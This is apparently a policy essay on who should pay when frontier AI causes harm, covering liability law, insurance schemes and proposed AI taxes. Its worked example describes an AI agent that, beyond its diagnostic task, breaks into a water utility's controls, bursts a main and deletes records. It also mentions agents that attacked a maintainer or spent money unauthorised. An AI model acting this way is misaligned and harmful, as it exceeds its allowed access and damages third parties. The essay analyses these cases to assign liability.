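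For a faulty design, product liability is closer to negligence than lawyers' usual label, "strict", suggests. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that since 1998 the leading guidance for judges has been to weigh a design's risks against its usefulness. California law is more favorable to victims. Once they show that the design caused their injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

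The company can also argue that its model isn't a product. In Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, the judge allowed product claims about defects in the app, but not about the ideas its chatbots expressed. Full strict liability applies to activities such as blasting with dynamite. Lawyers could argue that it should also apply to training frontier models, but courts have kept the list of such activities short.

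### Working through the water utility's claim

Suppose a maintenance firm asks an AI agent to find out why its remote monitoring is slow. While looking, the agent comes across a water utility's control panel and logs in with a default password. It raises the pressure, bursts a main and deletes the billing records. Repairing the main costs $60,000 and rebuilding the records $40,000. The utility sues the lab that built the agent for negligence and for selling a defective product.

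**Duty.** The utility would probably win on this point. The lab will say that it has never dealt with the utility and that the maintenance firm was running the agent. But companies generally have to take reasonable care not to cause physical damage to strangers, and the labs have published accounts of their own models breaking into strangers' computers. New York's RAISE Act also states that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. That passage doesn't give anyone a right to sue, but the utility's lawyer could quote it.

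**Breach or defect.** The plaintiff must say what the lab should have done differently. It could argue, for example, that the agent should have asked before changing settings on a machine its user didn't own. The lab can answer that an agent that asks too often is useless, and it holds most of the test results that would settle the question. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes that if a model does something closely analogous to a crime, a jury should hear the case even without more evidence of carelessness. Breaking into a computer would seem to qualify, but courts have not yet adopted the rule.

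**Causation.** The maintenance firm gave vague instructions, the utility left a default password in place, and the agent chose each step itself. California's AB 316 stops the lab from blaming the agent's autonomy, but the lab can still argue that nobody could have foreseen this particular chain of events. Yao reports that some legal scholars want courts to ask only whether this general type of failure was foreseeable. He thinks this test helps establish a duty but leaves open how to divide the blame.

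Yao would borrow from employment law. An employer usually pays if a delivery driver hits someone on the job, but not if the driver has gone off on a personal trip. Similarly, if the log shows that the agent left the firm's network without asking, the lab should bear more of the responsibility. Without the log, the utility would struggle to show who was responsible. Responsibility was also unclear in a real case from February 2026, when a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Its operator had given it wide freedom and reportedly hadn't read the post before it went out, so both the operator and the developer could say they hadn't chosen the words.

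**Damages.** The burst main is ordinary property damage. Courts disagree about whether deleted data is property, so the utility might not recover the cost of the records. A café that closed for two days because it had no water would probably get nothing. In 2019 California's highest court ruled that local businesses couldn't recover income they lost because of the Aliso Canyon gas leak, since it hadn't damaged their property. Heyneman's Davos bill would raise a similar problem, because product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial losses.

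If the court allowed only the $60,000 and put a quarter of the blame on the utility for its password, the utility would receive $45,000. An expert who can analyse a frontier model could easily cost more than that, and American litigants usually pay their own legal costs. Even a legally strong claim may not be worth bringing unless many victims can share the expense.

### Notice for workers

The 60-day notice rule comes from the federal WARN Act, which applies to employers with at least 100 staff. It covers the closure of a site with 50 or more jobs, and layoffs of at least 500 people at one site, or at least 50 if they make up a third or more of the staff there. An employer that breaks the law can owe each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits, and workers can sue for this themselves.

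But the duty falls on the employer. Meta has to warn its own staff before a mass layoff, while Anthropic doesn't have to warn people whose employers replace them with Claude.

Having employers report why they cut jobs could at least produce better statistics. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers that file layoff notices whether automation was a cause. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that none of about 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had said yes. Firms have little reason to admit it on a public form, and sometimes they may not know. A bill that Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced in November 2025 would make large companies report AI-related layoffs and jobs left unfilled because of AI to the Labor Department every quarter, but Congress hasn't passed it. Better data would help governments decide when to extend benefits, but the bill wouldn't provide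 money to displaced workers.

### Who can enforce a lab's promises

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have the most legal leverage over OpenAI. Because they protect charitable assets, both could have challenged its 2025 restructuring in court, and they used that power to win concessions. The nonprofit kept control of the company. A safety committee under the nonprofit can stop a release, and the company's directors must put its mission ahead of profit on safety questions. OpenAI also agreed to notify both attorneys general before making significant changes.

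OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general is more than a voluntary pledge because they can ask a court to make the company comply. But its terms are about prevention and control, and a person harmed by ChatGPT couldn't use them to claim money. Attorneys general also have limited staff, and one elected later may be less interested in enforcing the agreement.

Anthropic's public benefit status gives outsiders even less legal recourse. Under Delaware law, directors owe no duty to the people a company's conduct affects. Only shareholders can sue to make the directors weigh the public benefit. In a listed company, they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, so a few charities could together hold enough to sue. They would then have to show that the directors had failed to weigh the public benefit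 at all, or had weighed it in bad faith or with a conflict of interest. If they won, they would probably get a court order but no money for victims. A company can also drop the status, as xAI did in 2024.

Securities law has more force, because investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus. Suppose a lab tells investors that it tests every agent for break-ins but tests only half. An agent then shuts down a hospital, and the lab's share price falls. Under securities law, shareholders could recover some of their losses, but the hospital couldn't. If the lab were short of money, the shareholders' lawsuit might leave less to compensate the hospital. Still, the threat of a lawsuit gives managers a good reason to keep their safety claims true.

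The Federal Trade Commission can act if a company deceives consumers, and Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses an investigative demand from the agency. But getting refunds for consumers has been harder since 2021, when the Supreme Court took away the agency's usual way of seeking them.

Anthropic's fund is the promise that matters to the bookkeeper. If the company spent the fund's money on something else, investors might complain that the prospectus had misled them. She couldn't sue, because American courts rarely enforce a promise of a gift unless the person suing relied on it, and nobody has promised her a particular sum.

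### What the labs have lobbied for

Labs disagree in public about how much legal liability they should bear. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would have let California's attorney general sue a developer whose model contributed to mass harm. Anthropic asked legislators to focus the bill less on enforcing rules before harm occurred and more on holding companies responsible afterwards. After legislators made some of these changes, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

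The disagreement sharpened in April 2026, when WIRED reported that OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit developers' liability for catastrophes. The bill covered incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer that had published safety and transparency reports would be liable only if it had acted intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that this kind of law would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

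SB 3444 would have removed labs' liability for the greatest harms. A merely careless lab could have owed damages if it injured ten people but nothing if it injured a thousand. Labs would also have had less reason to pay for precautions beyond those they publish. There is still a reasonable argument for some limit on liability. Hyperdimensional points out that American law has restricted it for covid vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone towers, and that innovation often depends on such protection. Society might lose a great deal if fear of lawsuits kept a useful model off the market. SB 315, the law Illinois did enact, takes a different approach and requires outside evaluation.

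OpenAI's and Anthropic's national proposals concentrate on preventing disasters. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes an OpenAI framework that would copy the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states. The framework would also strengthen the federal centre that tests models, and prepare the country for biological and cyber attacks.

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, according to The Next Web's article that month, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that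 Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. These would bind his own company as well as its rivals, and some would cost it money. None would require labs to compensate victims or to insure against harming them.

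Congress may soon take up these ideas. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects more interest once Democrats take control of both chambers in January, although President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. The wording of the clause that overrides state law may matter most to victims, because the water utility's claim and most of the families' lawsuits against OpenAI rest on state law. If Congress overrode state law and copied SB 53 without the sentence that preserves people's other legal rights, labs could argue that victims had lost their right to sue.

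## Compulsory insurance, financial guarantees and shared compensation funds

Most countries require drivers to have insurance so that an injured pedestrian gets paid even if the driver has no savings. A legislature could similarly require frontier labs to provide a financial guarantee, which is proof that a firm can pay for harm it may cause, such as insurance, a bond or a deposit. It could also set up a compensation fund, a pool of money usually collected from an industry, which pays victims without requiring them to win a lawsuit.

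Either one would help the water utility or a patient injured by a model, but would do little for the bookkeeper. Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder owes, and no lab owes her anything for losing her job.

### Nuclear accidents

In the 1950s, American power companies would not build nuclear reactors without a limit on what an accident could cost them. Congress gave them one in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and in exchange required them to keep money available for victims. A reactor's owner bears all the liability to the public, even if a supplier was at fault, and gives up most of its legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

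The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover for nuclear accidents. Each nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, which adds $15 billion. A 5% surcharge can raise the combined total to $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress would have to approve any further payment, and the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

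The insurance is cheap. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fact sheet *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the average premium in 2025 as $1.5 million per site, or 0.3% of the cover. Owners make the shared payments only after an accident, and no accident has yet been large enough to require them.

The largest payout followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers had money available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Adjusters gave families cash for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't spend, and families returned several thousand dollars. Insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They paid about $71 million in total, including legal costs, and the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003.

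The scheme would fall short in a worse accident. Japan's Fukushima disaster in 2011, which involved three reactors, has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. The American industry's liability for a similar accident would be capped at $47.8 billion. Payment would also be slow. Each reactor could owe up to $158 million but would not have to contribute more than $24.7 million a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

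### Oil spills

The United States also has a fund that can pay for an oil spill straight away and recover the money from the company responsible. It held $9.6 billion at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). Most of the money came from a tax on oil, recently 9 cents a barrel. The law behind the fund covers lost profits as well as damaged property, so a fishing business can claim for a season it couldn't work. A similar rule would have let the café that closed when the water main burst claim for its lost profits.

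The fund mostly deals with modest spills. In recent years it has spent less than the interest it earned, which was $362 million in 2024. It can spend no more than $1.5 billion on any one incident. The Deepwater Horizon spill cost BP and the other companies about $67 billion, which they paid directly. If they had been unable to pay, the fund's current limit would have covered about 2% of that cost.

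Congress has repeatedly let the tax lapse. It stopped at the end of 1994 and didn't return until 2006, by which time the fund had shrunk to $485 million. It lapsed again on 31 December 2025, as the IRS (2026), the US tax agency, confirmed when it lowered the combined rate for the new year. The tax also exempts crude from oil sands, even though the fund may still have to pay when someone spills it.

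### Vaccine injuries

Since 1988, Americans who believe a vaccine injured them have been able to claim compensation from a public fund instead of suing the manufacturer. They don't have to show that anyone was careless. If their injury appears on an official table and meets its conditions, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. According to PolicyRisk, a public policy website, a tax of 75 cents a dose pays for the scheme.

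The programme had paid about $5.6 billion by August 2026, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the federal agency that runs it. It had compensated 13,310 claims and dismissed 13,360. Successful claimants have received about $378,000 on average. The programme generally pays claimants' lawyers too, even when a reasonable claim fails, so a family without savings can afford to try. But a claim still takes two to three years to decide. Payments for death and for pain and suffering are capped at $250,000, the limit Congress set in 1986, which now buys about a third of what it did then.

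No-fault schemes can also be much less generous than this. A separate American programme covers treatments and vaccines used in emergencies such as pandemics. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that the programme had received 14,760 claims by June 2026 and compensated 90. It had decided 8,004 of the claims and found 149 eligible. Claimants have only a year to apply, must pay their own lawyers and can't take a refusal to court. The more generous programme still doesn't cover Covid vaccines, as CBS News' *Why the COVID vaccine isn't part of an injury compensation court* explains.

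### Clean-up bonds for mines

Mines do predictable damage, and when one closes, somebody has to fill the pits and treat the water. US law therefore requires coal companies to provide a bond before they dig. If a company goes bankrupt, the regulator uses the bond to pay for the work. Federal and state regulators held about $10.2 billion in such guarantees in 2017, according to the Government Accountability Office, the US government's auditor.

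Some of that money was only promised, because regulators had let companies with strong finances "self-bond", pledging their own assets instead of paying a bank or insurer to stand behind them. Three of the largest coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with about $2 billion of self-bonds between them. Taxpayers were lucky that the companies survived and largely replaced the self-bonds with better guarantees. Bonds can also be far too small. When the owner of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado abandoned it in 1992, the state held a few million dollars for a clean-up that eventually cost well over $100 million.

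Withdrawing a model is a lab's closest equivalent to closing a mine. If the lab became insolvent, a bond could pay to keep the model running for six months, which would give users such as a county hospital time to switch. Bonds are a poor fit for accidents because nobody knows how large the bond should be.

### Proposals for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes adapting the nuclear model to what it calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Labs would be strictly liable for these events up to a cap, and would have to insure that liability. Their liability would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the lab, not from its customers or suppliers.

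The water utility's lawyers would find this much simpler than the negligence claim described earlier, because they wouldn't have to prove what the lab should have done differently or argue about the maintenance firm's instructions. But a burst main is not a catastrophe, so they might have to persuade someone that the agent controlling the pumps had nearly caused one.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a larger plan, a "tower" of cover in which private money pays first and the government pays part of what remains. The paper's many contributors include people from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues believe conventional insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if the industry cooperates on tests and data. Most of the money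 for catastrophes that a frontier lab might cause would have to come from elsewhere.

Some of the insurance could come from a mutual, a not-for-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. American nuclear operators already have one that covers damage to their own plants. Dattani, Trout and Kvist (2026) argue in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that a mutual of frontier labs would enforce standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. If OpenAI and Anthropic were both members, Anthropic's money would help pay for an accident at OpenAI, so Anthropic would have a reason to question OpenAI's safety practices beforehand. A captive insurer gives other labs no such reason, because it spends only its single owner's money.

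Unlike nuclear operators, which rarely compete for the same customers, labs compete fiercely, and Anthropic might not want a committee of rivals to inspect its unreleased models. The mutual would probably need its own inspectors, with a duty not to share what they learn with the members. Dattani, Trout and Kvist all work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance.

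Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from investors. A lab's insurer might sell $1 billion of bonds and put the proceeds in a trust. Investors earn a high rate of interest, but if a defined disaster happens, some or all of their money goes to pay claims. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* names hedge funds and other specialist investors as natural buyers. The money is already in the trust, so victims would get it even if the lab and its insurer were both bankrupt.

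The bonds might also give regulators useful information. If investors demanded twice as much interest after a lab released a new model, regulators would want to know why. But investors know much less about the model than the lab does, and somebody would first have to pay for a careful assessment. Trout and colleagues note that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market.

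Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes making labs collectively liable for catastrophic damage. If one lab couldn't pay in full, the others would cover the rest, so each would have a reason to monitor its rivals. This is somewhat unfair to a careful lab, which could have to help pay for damage caused by a reckless rival that ignored its advice. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes combining compulsory private insurance with an industry pool and federal reinsurance (insurance for insurers) for extreme losses.

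For small and frequent harms, no-fault compensation looks more practical. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, mentions an OpenAI agent that reportedly spent someone's money without permission. Few people would go to court over that. A fund could instead list the harms it covers, such as an unauthorised purchase or an agent's break-in, and pay a standard amount for each. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's revenue would raise about $68 million a year at its third-quarter pace, enough to pay 1,360 small firms $50,000 each. Claimants would still have to show that a model caused the harm, and the labs' logs could help them do so.

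Writing for CSIS, Allen proposes four measures to strengthen the insurance market, which would help the hospital buy cover. They would do less for strangers if a lab could still decide that insurance was too expensive and go without.

The cost of each option depends on how certain it is that the money will be available. This table uses invented rates to compare ways a lab could provide $10 billion.

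| Source of the $10 billion | Assumption | Yearly cost to the lab before any accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deposit in government bonds | The bonds earn 4%, and the lab's own projects would earn 10% | $600 million |
| Insurance | The premium is 2% of the cover | $200 million |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors want 8% on top of what the trust earns | $800 million |
| Payments from all labs after an accident | No money changes hands beforehand | Nothing |
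| Government promise | The government charges no fee | Nothing |

Insurance is cheaper than a deposit because an insurer can use the same capital to back many risks, provided they don't all cause losses at the same time. The last two options cost the labs nothing until there is an accident. Then either all the labs have to pay, including those that did nothing wrong, or taxpayers do.

### Whether insurance makes firms safer

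Firms may take less care once someone else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counteract it by charging safer firms less, making firms bear part of each loss, inspecting their work and refusing to cover reckless behaviour. If insurers do this well, firms may be more careful than they would be without insurance.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects examples of success and failure and finds the approach most promising for catastrophes that harm third parties. Insurers have less to add when a product injures its users, because customers already avoid such products. When third parties are harmed, insurers can make up for several weaknesses in the firm's own incentives. The firm may be judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages it owes), its founders may be overconfident, and it may underfund safety research because its rivals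 would benefit too. All of these seem likely to apply to frontier labs.

Insurers' past work on safety offers some encouragement. In 1894 American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, which was starting fires. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* adds that insurers set up a road safety institute in 1959, nearly a decade before the federal government acted, and that the institute developed crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. Deaths per mile fell by 90% over the twentieth century, although better roads, seat belts and drink-driving laws must also have helped. In medicine, researchers studied pooled malpractice claims to learn how patients were dying under anaesthesia, and deaths fell sharply as practice improved.

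Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent, and arguably a closer one. The Institute for Law & AI has published an argument that cyber insurers largely failed to reduce their customers' exposure to attacks and may do no better with AI. Insurers competing for business can set prices too low, or rely on questionnaires without checking the answers. Something similar may already be happening with AI. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of surveyed underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses said they had mature controls for autonomous agents.

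But cyber insurers have thousands of customers and can't examine each one closely, whereas an insurer of five labs could station engineers at every one. Trout prefers a narrow mandate, with one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that covers only catastrophes. He would not let a lab satisfy the law with its own captive insurer. He thinks a broad mandate covering every kind of AI harm would be worse. It would recreate the cyber market, where many insurers compete for many customers and have little reason to study any of them in depth.

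### A worked example with five labs

Suppose a country has five frontier labs of equal size (all figures here are invented). When a lab causes an accident, it pays the first $100 million itself and its insurer pays the next $1.9 billion. All five labs share any loss above $2 billion, up to $20 billion each, and no lab owes more than its share. They pay in yearly instalments of no more than $4 billion per lab. After that, the government pays up to $200 billion.

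| Who pays | Loss of $1 billion | Loss of $50 billion | Loss of $500 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lab at fault, before insurance | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Its insurer | $0.9 billion | $1.9 billion | $1.9 billion |
| All five labs together | Nothing | $48 billion, or $9.6 billion each | $100 billion, or $20 billion each |
| Government | Nothing | Nothing | $200 billion |
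| Nobody, unless the legislature votes for more | Nothing | Nothing | $198 billion |

One lab and its insurer would cover a $1 billion loss. The victims of a $50 billion loss would be paid in full, but the labs can raise only $20 billion a year between them, so the last payment would arrive in the third year. The government could advance the money and recover it from the labs later. Four of the labs would each pay $9.6 billion for an accident they didn't cause. Ideally, that prospect would lead them to take an interest in their rival's safety before an accident happened.

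In the $500 billion case, the victims receive $302 billion, or about 60% of their losses. That is three times what they got in the earlier bankruptcy example, but it assumes that the labs can pay. If the lab at fault collapsed before contributing its $20 billion, the victims would receive $20 billion less. The other four labs might also struggle to pay if frightened customers stopped using AI altogether. A bank guarantee for each lab's first $4 billion instalment would at least secure the first year's money.

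### The choices a legislature would face

The law would first have to decide which developers and which victims to include. California's threshold of 10^26 computing operations would pick out the developers of the largest models. A revenue threshold is easier to check but would miss small companies with dangerous models, which are the least likely to be able to pay. Among victims, people who don't use the developer's models have the strongest claim because they never agreed to the risk. The law could also cover injured users and override the $100 caps in their contracts. Covering lost income would help a café that has to close during an outage, but it would make the bill much larger because a single outage can close thousands of cafés.

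If the lab alone is liable to victims, they know whom to claim from. A hospital that switched off the model's safety checks could still have to pay. As Trout and colleagues note, the lab could normally recover money from others who shared the blame.

A trigger such as 50 serious injuries or $1 billion of damage is clear, but on its own it would exclude nearly everyone discussed in earlier sections, including the water utility. A separate no-fault fund for smaller harms would fill that gap. A board independent of the labs should decide whether an event qualifies, just as air accident investigators don't work for the airline. Near misses need different treatment because there may be no victims to pay. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes that courts award extra damages after a smaller accident that could easily have become a catastrophe, so that a lab doesn't profit from good luck.

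The cap is probably the most consequential choice. Without one, a lab with $248 billion, roughly what Anthropic has, could lose all of it in the $500 billion accident, covering about half of the damage. With the cap, it loses $20.1 billion, about 4% of the damage, so its financial incentive to prevent the accident falls by more than 90%. The other four labs now have a combined $80 billion at stake, but they can't control what their rival does.

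A legislature could keep the shared payments and drop the cap for the lab at fault. In the example, that lab would pay its full $248 billion, its insurer $1.9 billion and the other four labs a combined $80 billion. The government would pay the remaining $170.1 billion, which is within its limit, and the victims would be paid in full. In reality, some of the lab's money would go to its suppliers, so taxpayers would pay more. Paying this much would also ruin the lab, and its customers would lose their service. Even so, this seems better for the public than the capped version, and labs would presumably fight it much harder.

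Premiums should depend on how safe a lab is. If every lab paid the same, a reckless one would save nothing by improving. There are too few past accidents to set prices from, but an insurer could test how often a model violates its instructions and how quickly the lab notices. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments share summary scores from their classified tests, which no private insurer could run. Payments into the shared fund could also vary, so that a lab that failed a security inspection would owe twice as much as one that passed.

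Open-weight models are hard to insure because their developers can't recall them or see what people do with them, and may earn nothing from most copies. Requiring developers to insure every use forever would amount to a ban. One compromise is to require insurance at release, priced on what the model can do and lasting for a fixed number of years. Companies that sell access to the model, or build products on it, could insure their own use. This would still discourage some free releases, which help researchers and small businesses that can't afford the big labs' prices, and it wouldn't deal with criminals who run copies at home.

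A foreign lab that wants American customers is easier to regulate, because the US could require proof that it can pay for harm before it sells access to its models. Foreign oil tankers already have to prove that they can pay for a spill before they enter US ports. A foreign developer that posts a model online and sells nothing would not have the same reason to comply. Victims of harm from that developer's model, or from a model that nobody can identify, would need a compensation fund. In Britain, motor insurers jointly pay for a fund that compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers, so careful drivers bear part of the cost of hit-and-runs. Labs would object, with some reason, to paying for harm from a rival's free model, but the injured person is even less responsible for that harm.

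### Four objections

Many insurers doubt that anyone can price the risk. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that the think tank RAND also found it hard to price. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, replies that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and could ask them to do the same for AI disasters. Insurers also covered the first nuclear plants despite having very little experience of accidents.

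Accurate pricing matters less for the first layer than for losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. In the example, a 1% yearly chance of a full claim on the $1.9 billion policy would cost the insurer an average of $19 million a year. If the true chance were 10%, it would cost $190 million, which is still less than 0.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue. The lab could afford either price, though an insurer that guessed wrong might go bankrupt. For the larger losses, nobody knows whether the yearly chance is one in a hundred or one in a million, and a law that depends on a precise answer won't work.

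Critics of Price-Anderson call its cap a subsidy because reactor owners don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters say that victims get money faster and more reliably than they would from the courts. Both are right, and the subsidy can be estimated. If the government in the example faced a 0.1% yearly chance of paying its full $200 billion, its promise would be worth about $200 million a year, or $40 million per lab, which it could charge the labs as a fee. Tran asks whether the public should stand behind a private technology that, unlike vaccination, doesn't clearly provide a public good. A fee would partly address this concern, but taxpayers would still bear the risk that the government had set it too low.

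Some evidence supports the worry that a state backstop invites carelessness. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, and some building projects halted because lenders required the cover. Congress created a temporary federal programme to share future losses. It has been renewed four times, according to *Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop* (2024) by BENS, a group of business executives concerned with national security. Insurers pay the government no premium for this protection, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it has made people less careful.

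However, governments tend to rescue people after a disaster whether or not they have promised to. A lab that expects a rescue already has a reason to be careless, and it pays nothing for that protection. A formal backstop lets the government ask for something in return, such as a fee, security inspections or the right to see test results. The government should also pay last, as in the example, where the labs and the insurer lose $102 billion before it pays anything.

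Large labs might still welcome these requirements, because a start-up would find the same insurance bill much harder to pay. But the rules can vary with size. US federal regulations require $500 million of insurance for a large power reactor, but only $2.5 million for some small reactors. Labs could likewise share the cost of an accident according to revenue, so a company with 2% of the industry's revenue would owe at most $2 billion of the $100 billion in the example. A small lab that trains a model capable of shutting down hospitals should still need substantial cover, because the hospitals would lose as much as if a large lab had trained it.

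The members of a mutual insurer could also write safety standards that suit themselves and refuse to insure a new competitor. If the law required membership, a refusal would put that competitor out of business, so it would need the right to appeal to a regulator or to buy equivalent cover elsewhere.

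## Taxes on AI companies and public ownership of their shares

The bookkeeper needs support that doesn't depend on tracing her lost job to a particular lab. A government could tax AI companies as a group, or take shares in them, and spend the proceeds on anyone who is out of work.

Funding a safety net might not require a new tax. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) estimates that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to US federal revenue by 2030 under existing law, enough to give 7.2 million people $30,000 each. But the US taxes wages more heavily than investment income, so, as Anthropic points out, the government would collect a smaller share of national income if money moved from workers to shareholders. A tax on AI is partly insurance against a large loss of revenue. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to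 Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* cites a worst case in which worker displacement costs rich countries 15% of their tax revenue.

### Taxing AI use

Labs bill many business customers by the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. Congress could tax those tokens much as it taxes petrol or cigarettes.

The most detailed bill of this kind is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which the Texas Democrat Greg Casar introduced in the House of Representatives on 6 August. A large AI company would owe 2% of the market value of the tokens its models process or 3% of its revenue from AI services, whichever is greater. According to PRIA's summary of the bill, both rates would rise once unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work, passed 5%.

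The two calculations seem designed to back each other up. If Google runs a model inside a free search page, it sells nothing directly, but the tokens still have a value. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) explain in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* that each company defines its own tokens, so the same prompt can produce different counts in ChatGPT and Claude. If the tax depended only on the number of tokens, a lab could lower its tax by making each token longer. Taxing the tokens' value avoids this, though officials would have to decide what a free token is worth.

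Open-weight models are the bigger gap in a token tax, because a firm that runs one on its own computers buys no tokens. Rep. Greg Casar's bill would charge such a firm if it used the model to cut workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Judging by the answers on New York's layoff forms, few firms would volunteer that they had used a model this way.

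Labs would probably pass much of the tax on to their customers. If the bookkeeper's employer pays $5,000 a year for the model that replaced her, a 3% levy would add $150. The firm would still save nearly $45,000 a year by not paying her $50,000 salary, so the tax wouldn't protect her job. At these rates, the tax matters mainly as a source of revenue.

### What a 3% levy would raise

A 3% levy on Anthropic's annualised revenue of $68 billion would raise about $2 billion a year. Supporting a million displaced workers would cost $30 billion a year, so the levy would pay for 68,000 of them.

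To cover all one million people, Congress would have to charge Anthropic 44% of its revenue, or apply the 3% to $1 trillion of AI sales, nearly 15 times Anthropic's revenue. Revenue may well grow that much if AI becomes good enough to displace millions of people, but then more people would need help too.

The same $2 billion would support many more people if it were spent on wage insurance, about 510,000 at the earlier example's $4,000 a year. A small levy could therefore pay for a good programme if most displaced workers found other jobs, but it couldn't replace their wages if they didn't.

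Some Democrats would tax the data centres instead. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a bill by Andrea Salinas of Oregon that would charge one cent per kilowatt-hour and raise a projected $1.76 billion a year. Electricity is easier to measure than tokens, at least where a utility supplies it. But the tax would depend on how much power a model uses, not how many people it replaces, and Salinas would spend the money on things like affordable housing and public lands.

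### Taxing profits and capital gains

An excess-profits tax applies only to profit above what a normal investment would earn. The US used such taxes in both world wars. Economists tend to like the idea because a company that keeps most of its extra profit has little reason to invest less or raise its prices. Its owners therefore bear most of the cost.

In September, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a bill that would tax AI firms' excess profits, AI use and digital advertising. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) reports that his office didn't immediately answer when asked how much the taxes would raise. An excess-profits tax would currently raise nothing from Anthropic, which made an operating loss in the third quarter. A hypothetical 25% tax on profits above $50 billion would have raised about $23 billion from Alphabet and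 Meta in 2025, mostly from advertising.

Companies usually avoid a profits tax by moving their profits to a low-tax country. For example, a company can place the rights to its software there and have its American branch pay to use them. Wamhoff and colleagues expect AI companies to do this as other tech companies have, and favour a minimum tax on profits that foreign governments barely tax. A lab can also avoid the tax by spending its profits on more computing before they are taxed.

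Capital gains tax would reach the investors and founders. They now owe nothing until they sell their shares, and then they pay at most 20%, plus a surcharge, compared with a top rate of 37% on wages. If they die without selling, nobody ever pays tax on the gain up to that point.

Donated shares aren't subject to capital gains tax. If Anthropic's founders sold the $28 billion of stock they haven't pledged to give away, taxing the gain like wages would raise a one-time sum of up to $4.8 billion more than the current rate would. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, has proposed taxing the very rich on such gains every year, whether or not they sell. A 20% tax on the founders' whole $140 billion stake would raise $28 billion, almost enough to support a million workers for a year. But if the shares then fell by 70%, the founders would have a fair claim to a partial refund.

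Wamhoff and colleagues also want to change how businesses deduct their costs. A firm that buys a $500,000 machine can deduct the whole price in the first year. If it pays an employee the same amount over ten years, it deducts the wages over ten years. The total deduction is the same, but the firm gets the machine's tax saving sooner, which makes replacing people a little more attractive. Lawmakers could end this advantage without defining AI.

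### Charging employers for layoffs

A levy on employers that replace staff with AI comes closest to making someone pay for a particular lost job. A levy of $10,000 a job would raise $10 billion from a million layoffs, a third of the cost of supporting those workers for a year.

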